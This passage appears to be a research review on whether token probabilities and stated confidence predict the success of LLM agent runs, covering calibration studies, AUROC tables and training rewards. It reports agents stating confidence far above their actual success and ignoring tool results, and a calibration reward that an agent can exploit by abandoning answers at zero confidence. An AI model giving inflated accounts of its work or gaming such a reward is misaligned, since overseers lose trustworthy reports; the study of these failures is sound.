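P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

The competing method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, comes from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) by Zhang, Xiong and Wu. It uses the same token probabilities but describes each run by 48 features, which cover how confidence changes between steps, its values at the first and last steps, its stability, and the structure of the run. A similar formula with one fitted weight per feature gives the probability of success. Two runs with a mean of 0.90 can therefore receive different scores if confidence was steady in one and fell sharply at the end of the other.

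Mammen and colleagues divided the runs into five parts and scored each part with formulas fitted on the other four. Each cell gives the AUROC of the simple score, followed by that of Holistic Trajectory Calibration:

| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.51 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.48 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.65 |

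Holistic Trajectory Calibration was better in all nine settings. This is the strongest evidence here that token probabilities contain information about a run's outcome that a plain average discards. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from confidence, because some of the 48 features describe the structure of the run, and the turn counts above show that structure alone can predict success fairly well. The formulas were also fitted and tested on the same model and kind of task, so the result may not carry over to a new tool or model.

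The simple score looks much better when judged only by its calibration. It had the lowest ECE in four of the nine settings. For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, its ECE was almost perfect at 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, so it behaved much like the flat score in the opening example. DeepSeek-Coder solved 35.6% of these tasks, and predicting 0.356 for every task would give a Brier score of 0.229, nearly the same as the simple score's 0.230.

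Probes trained on the models' internal activations did even better. The best probe in each setting reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84.

### The agent's verdict and repeated runs

Bouchard and Chauhan also compared token confidence with methods that do not score the text of the actions. On BFCL-v4, P(True) for the whole run had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models, higher than any of the token scores they tested on that benchmark. In telecom and retail, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

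On the airline tasks, P(True) ranged from 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.66 for MiniMax-M3. Overall ability doesn't explain the spread. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both solved 74% of these tasks, but P(True) scored 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Agreement was measured by running every task three more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If one run looks up a booking and cancels it, and another does both and also issues a refund, the two runs share two of three tools, so their agreement in actions is 0.67.

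| Type of score | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| P(True) and stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement in actions | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement in closing messages | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement in outcome, judged by a model | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages use the best-performing variant of each type for each combination of model and task set, selected after the results were known. This favours types with many variants. Token probabilities had twelve variants, more than any other type, but still ranked fourth of the five types.

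Agreement between runs is an imperfect sign of success because an agent can repeat the same mistake, particularly on tasks it almost never solves. On *τ²-Bench*, the judging model found the same outcome in 95% of pairs in which both runs succeeded, 40% of pairs in which both failed, and 22% of pairs in which only one succeeded.

Each time an agent repeats a whole run, it gets new observations, unlike when it repeats an answer to the same transcript. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the repetition of single answers with gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, sampling the next action five times from a fixed transcript at each of 647 decision points. Agreement between these actions predicted success with an AUROC of at most 0.59, compared with 0.65 for judged agreement between whole runs. Only 12 of the 50 main runs had succeeded, so the gap could be due to chance.

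New observations from repeated runs help detect a false belief only if they differ between runs. Suppose an agent edits a file in four runs, and the edit tool returns "ok" every time but fails to save the edit in one of them. If the agent never reads the file back, a judge that sees only the transcripts will conclude that all four runs had the same outcome.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Token confidence can also predict success just because it reflects how hard the task is. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied agents in eight scientific domains. For one of their three models, GPT-OSS-120B, they recorded the log-probability of every token it wrote and averaged these over all runs in each domain.

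In domains with a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, the mean log-probability was −0.20, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.82. It was about −0.27, or 0.76, for identifying molecules from spectra, identifying ions in a solution and planning chemical syntheses. Token confidence was therefore higher in the procedural domains, where agents also generally succeeded more often.

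The researchers connect this difference to an experiment in which they started an agent with part of an earlier successful run. One or two good steps raised its success rate in the procedural domains, but it needed nearly the whole run in the three harder domains. They interpret low token confidence as a sign that a task requires more than a little help. That may be right, but difficulty could explain both findings, and they did not compare successful and failed runs within the same domain.

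The higher token probabilities in the procedural domains did not seem to come with better use of evidence. The researchers had a language model annotate how agents used what their tools returned. In 82% of runs in these domains, an agent obtained a result and went on without taking it into account, compared with 60% in the domains that required testing hypotheses. The comparison is loose because the annotations cover all three models and the log-probabilities cover only one.

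A confidence score can seem to predict failure when it only reflects a difference between domains. In an invented example, an agent solves 90 of 100 easy tasks and 30 of 100 hard ones. Every easy run scores 0.82 and every hard run 0.76, so the score does not separate successes from failures within either group. Over all 200 runs, its AUROC is still 0.81, because most successes are easy runs and most failures are hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes the same objection to scores pooled over tasks and steps, which mix real ability to predict failure with the difficulty of the task and the depth of the run.

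### What can make a run fail

All these studies predict a run's grade, but a false belief about the environment is only one possible cause of a bad grade. In the *τ²-Bench* tasks, a run fails if it reaches the step limit. In some airline tasks, it also fails if the agent never tells the customer a required piece of information, even when the booking is correct. The simulated customer can also cause a failure by behaving wrongly. In the InterCode SQL tasks, the instructions forbid the agent to change any data, so a failure is unlikely to come from the agent wrongly believing it has changed something.

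An AUROC computed over whole runs reveals little about any one cause of failure. Suppose a fifth of failures come from false beliefs. A score that perfectly separates these failures from successful runs, but is no better than guessing on the other failures, has an overall AUROC of 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The overall AUROC is also 0.60 if the score is no better than guessing on false beliefs and has an AUROC of 0.625 on the other failures, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.60. The overall value therefore doesn't show whether token confidence can detect false beliefs.

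Bouchard and Chauhan also leave out observation uncertainty, and the averages that Oh and colleagues tested omit it too. Including it would not expose a false "ok", but it might help detect partly visible faults, such as a table with fewer rows than the agent's earlier results suggest.

Another obstacle is that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, as Oh and colleagues note. Even if a company provides them for ordinary text, it may not do so for tool calls. Bouchard and Chauhan avoided this problem by having their agents write every action as plain text, but most agents in use do not call tools this way. The evidence therefore comes mainly from small or open models in a special set-up.

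Grading single steps would reflect the agent's beliefs more closely than grading whole runs, but only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed grade every turn.

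## Confidence at single steps compared with whether the step was right

To grade a single step, we first have to decide what makes it right. Suppose the invoice agent's edit tool returns "ok" without saving anything, and the agent then calls another tool to close ticket 312, where the user reported the bug. The call is well-formed, because the tool exists and accepts a ticket number. It is also justified, because everything in the transcript indicates that the bug is gone. But it is not state-correct, because the file on disk still contains the faulty line and the ticket should stay open.

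Other calls at the same point would get different grades:

| Next call | Well-formed | Justified by the transcript | State-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ticket 312 | yes | yes | no |
| Close a ticket without giving its number | no | no | no |
| Make the same edit again | yes | no | yes |
| Read the file back | yes | yes | yes |

Only the state-correct label can reveal a hidden divergence, and even that label does not directly measure whether the agent's beliefs are true. For example, reading the file back is state-correct even if the agent wrongly believes that the edit worked.

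### Few benchmarks grade steps

The survey by Oh and colleagues found only four benchmarks that grade every turn. Benchmarks that grade only the end of a run were about three times as common as those that check milestones along the way. The main obstacle to grading every turn is the cost of labelling. A run can exceed a hundred steps, and a person may need a couple of hours just to understand a task and its rules. Frontier models could do the labelling instead, but many researchers cannot afford to run them on so many long transcripts.

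An easier method is to compare confidence with the outcome of the whole run. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to compute a confidence for every step from token probabilities, then compare the average or lowest value in each run with whether the run succeeded. But if a failed run contains nineteen good steps and one bad one, its outcome does not show which step was bad.

Mao's planned score does take tool results into account:

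confidence = δ × raw score + (1 − δ) × previous confidence × γ

The raw score comes from the token probabilities of the agent's reasoning at the current step, and δ sets its weight. The factor γ is the probability that the model had given to the kind of result the last tool call returned, estimated from its probabilities for words such as "found" and "failed".

Suppose δ is 0.4, and the raw score and the previous confidence are both 0.9. If the tool returns an error that the model had given a probability of 0.03, confidence falls to 0.38. If it returns an "ok" that the model had given a probability of 0.95, confidence is 0.87, whether or not the tool saved the edit. The score could therefore respond to an unexpected error message, but not to a false "ok".

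### Token probabilities of single tool calls

Requests that need only one tool call are easier to label because a dataset can include the right call for each. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) used such a dataset to test how well confidence scores identify wrong calls. Three Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters wrote calls for 750 requests involving 50 tools. A call counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference call, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had found by running its attempts and using the feedback.

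This label mostly measures whether a call is well-formed and justified, since the request and the call are both in the transcript. In the paper's example of a wrong call, a user asks how many grand slams Serena Williams has won, but the call contains the name "venus williams". The label also counts a different call as wrong even if it would return the same answer.

The researchers computed token confidence as the product of each call's token probabilities, leaving out fixed formatting. They measured its calibration with a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. To correct the scores, they sorted 1,500 other labelled calls into 25 bins by token confidence and gave each new call a score equal to the share of correct calls in its bin. A call with a token confidence of 0.95 would get a corrected score of 0.60 if only 60% of the labelled calls in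 its bin were right.

They then used the scores to decide which calls to execute. In the strictest setting, a correct call earned 1 point, a wrong call lost 9 points, and not acting scored 0. Under these rules, executing a call is worthwhile only if its probability of being right exceeds 0.9.

| Model | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, corrected | Points per request, raw | Points per request, corrected | Points per request, MICE |
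|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.184 | 0.041 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.050 | −0.58 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.036 | −1.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With raw token confidence, all three models did worse than an agent that never acts. Llama3.2-3B's loss of 1.53 points implies that it wrote a wrong call with a token confidence above 0.9 for at least 17% of requests. With the corrected scores, the models avoided these losses, apparently because almost no calls still passed the threshold.

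MICE, the method proposed in the paper, derives the text that each intermediate layer of the network would have produced and measures how similar that text is to the final call. A classifier combines these similarities with the token confidence. The version in the table, which uses a random forest as the classifier, scored slightly above zero even in the strictest setting.

In an analysis of the classifier for Llama3-8B, token confidence was about three times as important as any other input. It therefore helps identify wrong calls, although its raw values are much too high. Subramani and colleagues did not compare token confidence with stated confidence.

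Their result does not extend to false beliefs about the environment. If a user asked the invoice agent to close the ticket once the bug was fixed, the call to close ticket 312 could match the reference call exactly even if the bug was not fixed.

### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

Multiplying the step confidences does not reliably give the probability that a run succeeds, even when every step has a reliable label. Lin, Lan and colleagues show this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with an agent that takes two steps, both of which depend on the same fair coin.

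Suppose a single coin flip decides both steps of a run, and both succeed on heads and fail on tails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two values gives a 0.25 probability that the run succeeds, but the true probability is 0.5. Now suppose the second step succeeds on tails instead. The confidence of 0.5 in each step is still calibrated and the product is still 0.25, but the run can never succeed.

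The missing information is the correlation between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their correlation is ρ, then

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. This is close to the simple product, 0.81, but the difference can become very large in a long run. Twenty steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 12% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if they fail only when the same edit wasn't saved. A false belief can create this correlation because it can spoil every later step that relies on it.

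The argument assumes that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do, so it does not apply directly to agents that repair their mistakes. It also depends on how steps are labeled, since one could count a step as right only if the run can still succeed afterwards. If the steps need opposite sides of the coin, the first step would then never be right, and a confidence of 0.5 in it would be miscalibrated. This label removes the counterexample, but usually nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed.

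Overconfidence at single steps can matter more than correlation between steps. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions and state its confidence in each answer. Its average stated confidence was between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the condition, but only 73% to 79% of its answers were right. Based on the product of the four stated confidences, it should have answered all four questions correctly in 65% to 91% of chains, but it did so in only 29% to 42%.

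### Checking forecasts during a run

To avoid the need for step labels, Lin and colleagues also have the agent forecast, at each step, whether the whole run will succeed. They propose a measure of how well these forecasts are calibrated, called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. It pairs every forecast with the final outcome of its run, puts the forecasts from all steps and runs into bins, and averages the gaps as in ordinary ECE:

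TC-ECE = sum over bins of (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share from successful runs − average forecast|

Pooling all steps can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains 100 early forecasts and 100 late ones, all of 0.70. If 85 of the early forecasts and 55 of the late ones come from successful runs, the overall success rate is 70%, which matches the forecasts, so the bin adds nothing to TC-ECE. But the early forecasts were too low by 0.15 and the late ones too high by 0.15. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step.

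The experiments covered four combinations of model and task. In HotpotQA, an agent answers questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 300 questions. In ALFWorld, an agent acts in a simulated household described in text, with at most 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and gave a forecast for the run.

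The signed gaps became more positive during the run in all four cases:

| Task and model | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts. The increase occurs partly because successful runs often end early, so most of the runs that continue fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. At the sixth step in HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts still averaged 0.45, although only 13% of the runs that reached that step succeeded.

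Correcting the forecasts without accounting for the step number made this problem harder to see. For Qwen2.5-32B, the gap at the sixth step grew from 0.32 to 0.41, even though the correction reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, which looks like near-perfect calibration.

### Comparison with the step number

Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' confidence with a baseline similar to the turn count, a simple formula that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. The AUROC values below compare forecasts from single steps rather than one score per run:

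| Task and model | Stated forecast | Product of stated step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated forecast did slightly better than the step number, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number, which had an AUROC of only 0.495 because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short. But Gemini's forecasts were badly calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248.

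On ALFWorld, the step number predicted the outcome better than the stated forecast did for both models, because failing runs tend to continue to the step limit. Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.29 means that its forecasts were usually higher in failed runs than in successful ones. As with the signed gaps, this is probably because most late forecasts come from failing runs, in which the model remained confident. Lin and colleagues corrected these forecasts too, which lowered the TC-ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001. But the AUROC was then 0.498, so the corrected forecasts were as uninformative as the flat score in the opening example.

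### Stated confidence at wrong steps

ALFWorld also allows a direct check of single steps, because it includes a planner that can compute the remaining plan from the actual state of the household. The main label counts a step as right if it does not lengthen that plan, so it is a state-correct label. It can count a sensible step as wrong, for example when the agent searches a distant cupboard for an object that turns out to be elsewhere.

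Lin and colleagues used this label to find the first wrong step in each run. On average, it came about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' average stated confidence in their actions at that step was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively.

Those values would be more worrying if confidence were normally lower at right steps, but Llama's confidence hardly changed at the first error. About 96% of its steps were right, and its stated confidence was below the share of right steps by 0.11 early in the run and 0.13 late in the run, so its usual confidence was roughly 0.83 to 0.85. Despite this underconfidence about single steps, Llama was very overconfident about the run.

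In about 60% of the runs with an error, the remaining plan later returned to the length it had before the mistake. Yet only 10% of these runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to undo the damage, so a warning would have to come very early to help.

They also measured how far errors occur together. For each step, they correlated whether it was right with whether all earlier steps had been right, comparing repeated runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty could not produce the correlation. They repeated this with two stricter labels:

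| Label for a right step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not lengthen the remaining plan | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Is an admissible action | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Makes strict progress | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The correlation of 0.02 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but both models have clear correlations under the stricter labels. Even under the lenient label, the effect accumulates over steps. Multiplying Qwen's success rates for the first 20 steps gives a 0.49 probability of making no mistake, but the observed probability was 0.62.

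These results are about stated confidence, not token confidence. The label also does not show why a step was wrong. The agent may have had a false belief about the household, or it may have known where everything was but planned badly.

### Token probabilities at steps with a known false belief

A direct test would compare the token probabilities of actions based on false beliefs with those of actions based on true ones. A brief search found no study that does this. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest because it measures both beliefs and action probabilities.

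Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid where it must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At many points in the model's reasoning, the researchers made it choose immediately among four directions and recorded the probability of each. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. A planner determined the correct move for each state, and across all these points the most probable move was optimal 76.7% of the time.

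To estimate the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that infer facts such as the agent's position from the network's activations. In grid states absent from the training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterwards, even though the model became more certain of its move.

That does not mean its belief became less accurate, because the probes may have missed information that the network still held. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly, its uncertainty about the state fell as it settled on a move. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway, so the steps were wrong although the belief was right. The prompt also showed the whole grid at every step, so the experiment could not produce a hidden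 divergence between the model's belief and the environment.

Researchers could label the steps for a direct test with the method in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026). It compares the belief an agent writes down with the exact posterior, the correct probability of each possible state given the evidence so far. This identifies turns where the agent names a single answer before the evidence supports one. Such a belief is unjustified but can still be right, so a test would also need a record of the actual state.

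The independence argument already settles the result for hidden divergences, but a test would be informative for visible ones. Researchers could run an open model on pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether they contain an error message, and select the cases in which the agent overlooks the message. If the message still lowers the token probability of the agent's next action in those cases, token confidence can reveal some errors that the agent misses.

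## Stated confidence during a run and at its end

An agent may overlook an error message, write its next action with a high token probability, and still give a low number when asked how sure it is, because answering requires it to judge the work so far and writing the next action does not. On one set of tool-use tasks, P(True), a score based on a similar question, ranked runs better than every token score that Bouchard and Chauhan tried. But they asked the question at the end of each run, when a wrong payment or deletion has usually gone through, so a stated number would be more useful if it provided a warning earlier.

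### The last number in a research run

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked both kinds of score through long research runs. Their agents answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. The set included 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Five open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B) to a trillion (Kimi K2.6), made eight attempts at each question. At every step, the agent wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 and the researchers recorded its token probabilities. Another language model then compared the final answer with the correct one.

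At the end of the run, stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows how much each score varied across these combinations, using the rule for combining steps that most often worked best for that score.

| Score | Part of the run used | Lowest AUROC | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | last step | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
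| Perplexity | last step | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | step with the highest value | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Probability of the least probable token | whole run | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Entropy at the most uncertain token | whole run | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence beat all four token scores in every combination. When Li and colleagues tried five other rules for each score, only one token score beat stated confidence, for Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp (0.82 against 0.79).

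The token scores were sometimes informative. Perplexity at the last step scored 0.85 for Qwen3.5-122B on BrowseComp, but it was close to chance for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the other two benchmarks and for Kimi K2.6 on all three. An operator would have to test it on each model and task before relying on it.

For two of the models, the researchers also measured agreement between the eight attempts at each question. Agreement mostly ranked runs less well than a single stated confidence score, although semantic entropy computed from how often each answer occurred did better on Humanity's Last Exam.

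### Little warning before the end

Stated confidence performs much worse earlier in the run. The next table gives its AUROC at four points, averaged over the three benchmarks and limited to runs of at least eleven steps.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
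| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Averaged over all fifteen combinations, no score exceeded 0.60 halfway through the run, and none reached 0.70 even at 90%. The token scores were weaker than stated confidence throughout. Using the lowest confidence the agent had stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined stated confidence with the four token scores did no better than stated confidence alone.

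Of the runs with a stated confidence below 0.8 at the halfway point, 68% go on to fail. Since 62% of all runs fail, stopping the runs below this threshold is hardly better than stopping runs at random. At the end, 95% of the runs below the same threshold have failed, but they account for only 46% of all failures.

Stated confidence was also far too high. It averaged 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

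The early weakness may come partly from the question. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the current action was to return relevant information. An accurate answer to that can still be useless for predicting whether the run will succeed. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with Qwen3.5-122B, which asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct final answer. Stated confidence was again a weak predictor early on and improved sharply at the end. But agents often leave the path they are on, so these prompts still did not ask about the run as a whole.

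### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute much of the early weakness to this habit, which they call path switching. In one BrowseComp run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and finally for headmasters who fit both descriptions. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches. It then found the right man, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. Halfway through, this successful run had lower confidence than the average run.

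To count switches, the researchers searched the agents' text for 24 patterns of the kind "let me try a different approach". In 200 hand-labelled runs, the patterns produced almost no false positives but missed about a quarter of the switches. The researchers found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

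They then aligned the runs at their last detected switch and correlated stated confidence with whether the final answer was right. In each of the five steps before the switch, the correlation was weaker than 0.15 in every combination of model and benchmark. After the switch it rose steadily, reaching between 0.3 and 0.5 at the fifth step.

Question difficulty, rather than path switching, could explain this result if hard questions both caused more switches and made confidence less informative. To check this, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. The AUROC of stated confidence rose after the last switch in all three groups, from 0.49 to 0.74 for hard questions, 0.54 to 0.82 for medium ones and 0.57 to 0.77 for easy ones.

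That rules out difficulty as the whole explanation. But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes informative anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether confidence became more informative because the agent had settled on a path or because it had gathered nearly all its evidence. Comparing runs at the same distance from the end, some of which had settled long before and others only just, could separate the two. Humanity's Last Exam also fits the account less well. Most of its runs had no detected switch, yet early confidence was weak there too, although undetected switches and the exclusion of short runs make this evidence less certain.

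Weak early scores can come from path switching as well as from false beliefs. An agent may correctly judge that its current search is going badly, state 55% confidence, then abandon that search and find the answer another way. All its beliefs were true, but its low confidence lowers the AUROC because the run succeeded. Another agent may state 90% because it has mistaken the wrong man for the right one, which also lowers the AUROC. So an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through a run doesn't measure how often agents are wrong about the world, or how often their confidence fails to reflect those errors. The two explanations can overlap, since discovering that a belief was false is a common reason to switch.

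Agents that change files are less free to start over, because the effects of their earlier commands remain. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Agents switched paths in only half of the runs, and the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. The path-switching account would predict this, but command-line tasks differ from web research in many other ways, notably in returning error messages.

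The transcript can also show signs of trouble that the agent's stated confidence doesn't reflect. In a small test on GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs, a second model, GLM-5.1, read each run up to a given point and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its warnings had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the second model's warnings.

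### Coding agents asked before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance that a task would succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent changes several files of a real software project and hidden tests check the result. A separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the estimates. Before the work, this second agent saw the task and the project's files. During the work, it also saw the run so far. Afterwards, it saw the proposed change, already applied to the files. It could read files but not run any code.

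The table compares the average estimate with the actual success rate. In the last column, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
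| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Only one of the eighteen averages, Claude's at 75% of the run, is below the actual rate. The estimates also barely separated good changes from bad ones. After the work, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Before the work, it was slightly higher for all three (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although the agent knew less at that point. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

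Stated confidence fell during runs by nearly the same amount whether they succeeded or failed, so the drop was a poor sign that a run would fail. For Claude, confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible change raises the reviewing agent's confidence. In one case, a change added a field to the list of data that a program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being right. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change failed. The evidence of the bug was already in the files, and the instruction to look for bugs led the model to use it.

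Looking for bugs lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for good and bad changes (0.11 and 0.12). This corrected the average estimate but did not help distinguish good changes from bad ones. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the estimates more for bad changes, although the difference could be due to chance.

These results are often relevant to deployed coding agents, but they concern a different error from the unsaved edit. The reviewing agent could open the changed files, so it didn't have to rely on a tool's "ok". It had accurate information about the files' contents but misjudged whether they would solve the problem. It also had not done the work itself and had no test results.

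### Search tools and code interpreters

The kind of tool an agent uses may affect how sure it sounds. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The researchers compared three versions: one without tools, one only instructed to use the tool, and one also trained to use it with reinforcement learning. To keep the comparison fair, they measured average stated confidence only on questions all three versions got wrong.

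| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, while the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues' explanation is that a faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns some text, and the agent treats having searched as if it were evidence for the answer.

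If that is right, an edit tool that returns "ok" whether or not it saved the file would affect the agent's confidence as a search tool does, because its output never contradicts the agent's belief. The experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because every search question was factual and every code question was mathematical. The model started out more confident in mathematics, so its confidence had more room to fall. Instructing it to use the code interpreter, without training it to do so, also made it worse at mathematics, which may partly explain its lower confidence. The version trained to use the interpreter is better evidence, because it solved more problems than the version without tools and was still less confident when wrong.

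The code interpreter did not make the model well calibrated either. It remained 87% to 89% sure of answers that were wrong.

### Training the number

If agents state poor numbers when asked, one remedy is to train them to state better ones. Xuan and colleagues rewarded their search agents for both correct answers and suitable confidence. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* for the stated confidence, one version of the reward was

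reward = y − (c − y)²

Under this formula, an answer stated with zero confidence earns zero whether it is wrong (0 − 0) or correct (1 − 1). An unsure agent can therefore avoid a negative reward by giving up on the answer and stating zero confidence. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-3B's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.60 to 0.94, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to 22%, so a very high AUROC doesn't prove that an agent is good. Another version of the reward guaranteed that any correct answer earned more than any wrong one. With that version, accuracy rose slightly, from 43% to 46%, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70.

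Those rewards depend on a single final answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the idea to every step of a longer run. It argues that the correctness of a single step is "ill-defined", because a long task has many valid solutions and several actions may be right at the same point. The only clear label is whether the run succeeds. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, therefore stated at each step its confidence that the run would succeed and received a reward of 1 − (c − y)², where *y* now stands for the outcome of the run.

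An agent maximizes this reward, on average, by stating the true probability of success. If 20% of runs succeed from a given point, an agent that states 0.2 receives an average reward of 0.84, one that states 0.5 receives 0.75, and one that states 0.9 receives 0.35.

The argument about steps holds for actions but not for beliefs. A household agent may have three equally good ways to find a mug, so there is no single correct next action, but its belief that the mug is in the cupboard is still either true or false. Labelling every step with the outcome of its run trains the agent to recognize which runs fail, but not specifically which of its beliefs are false.

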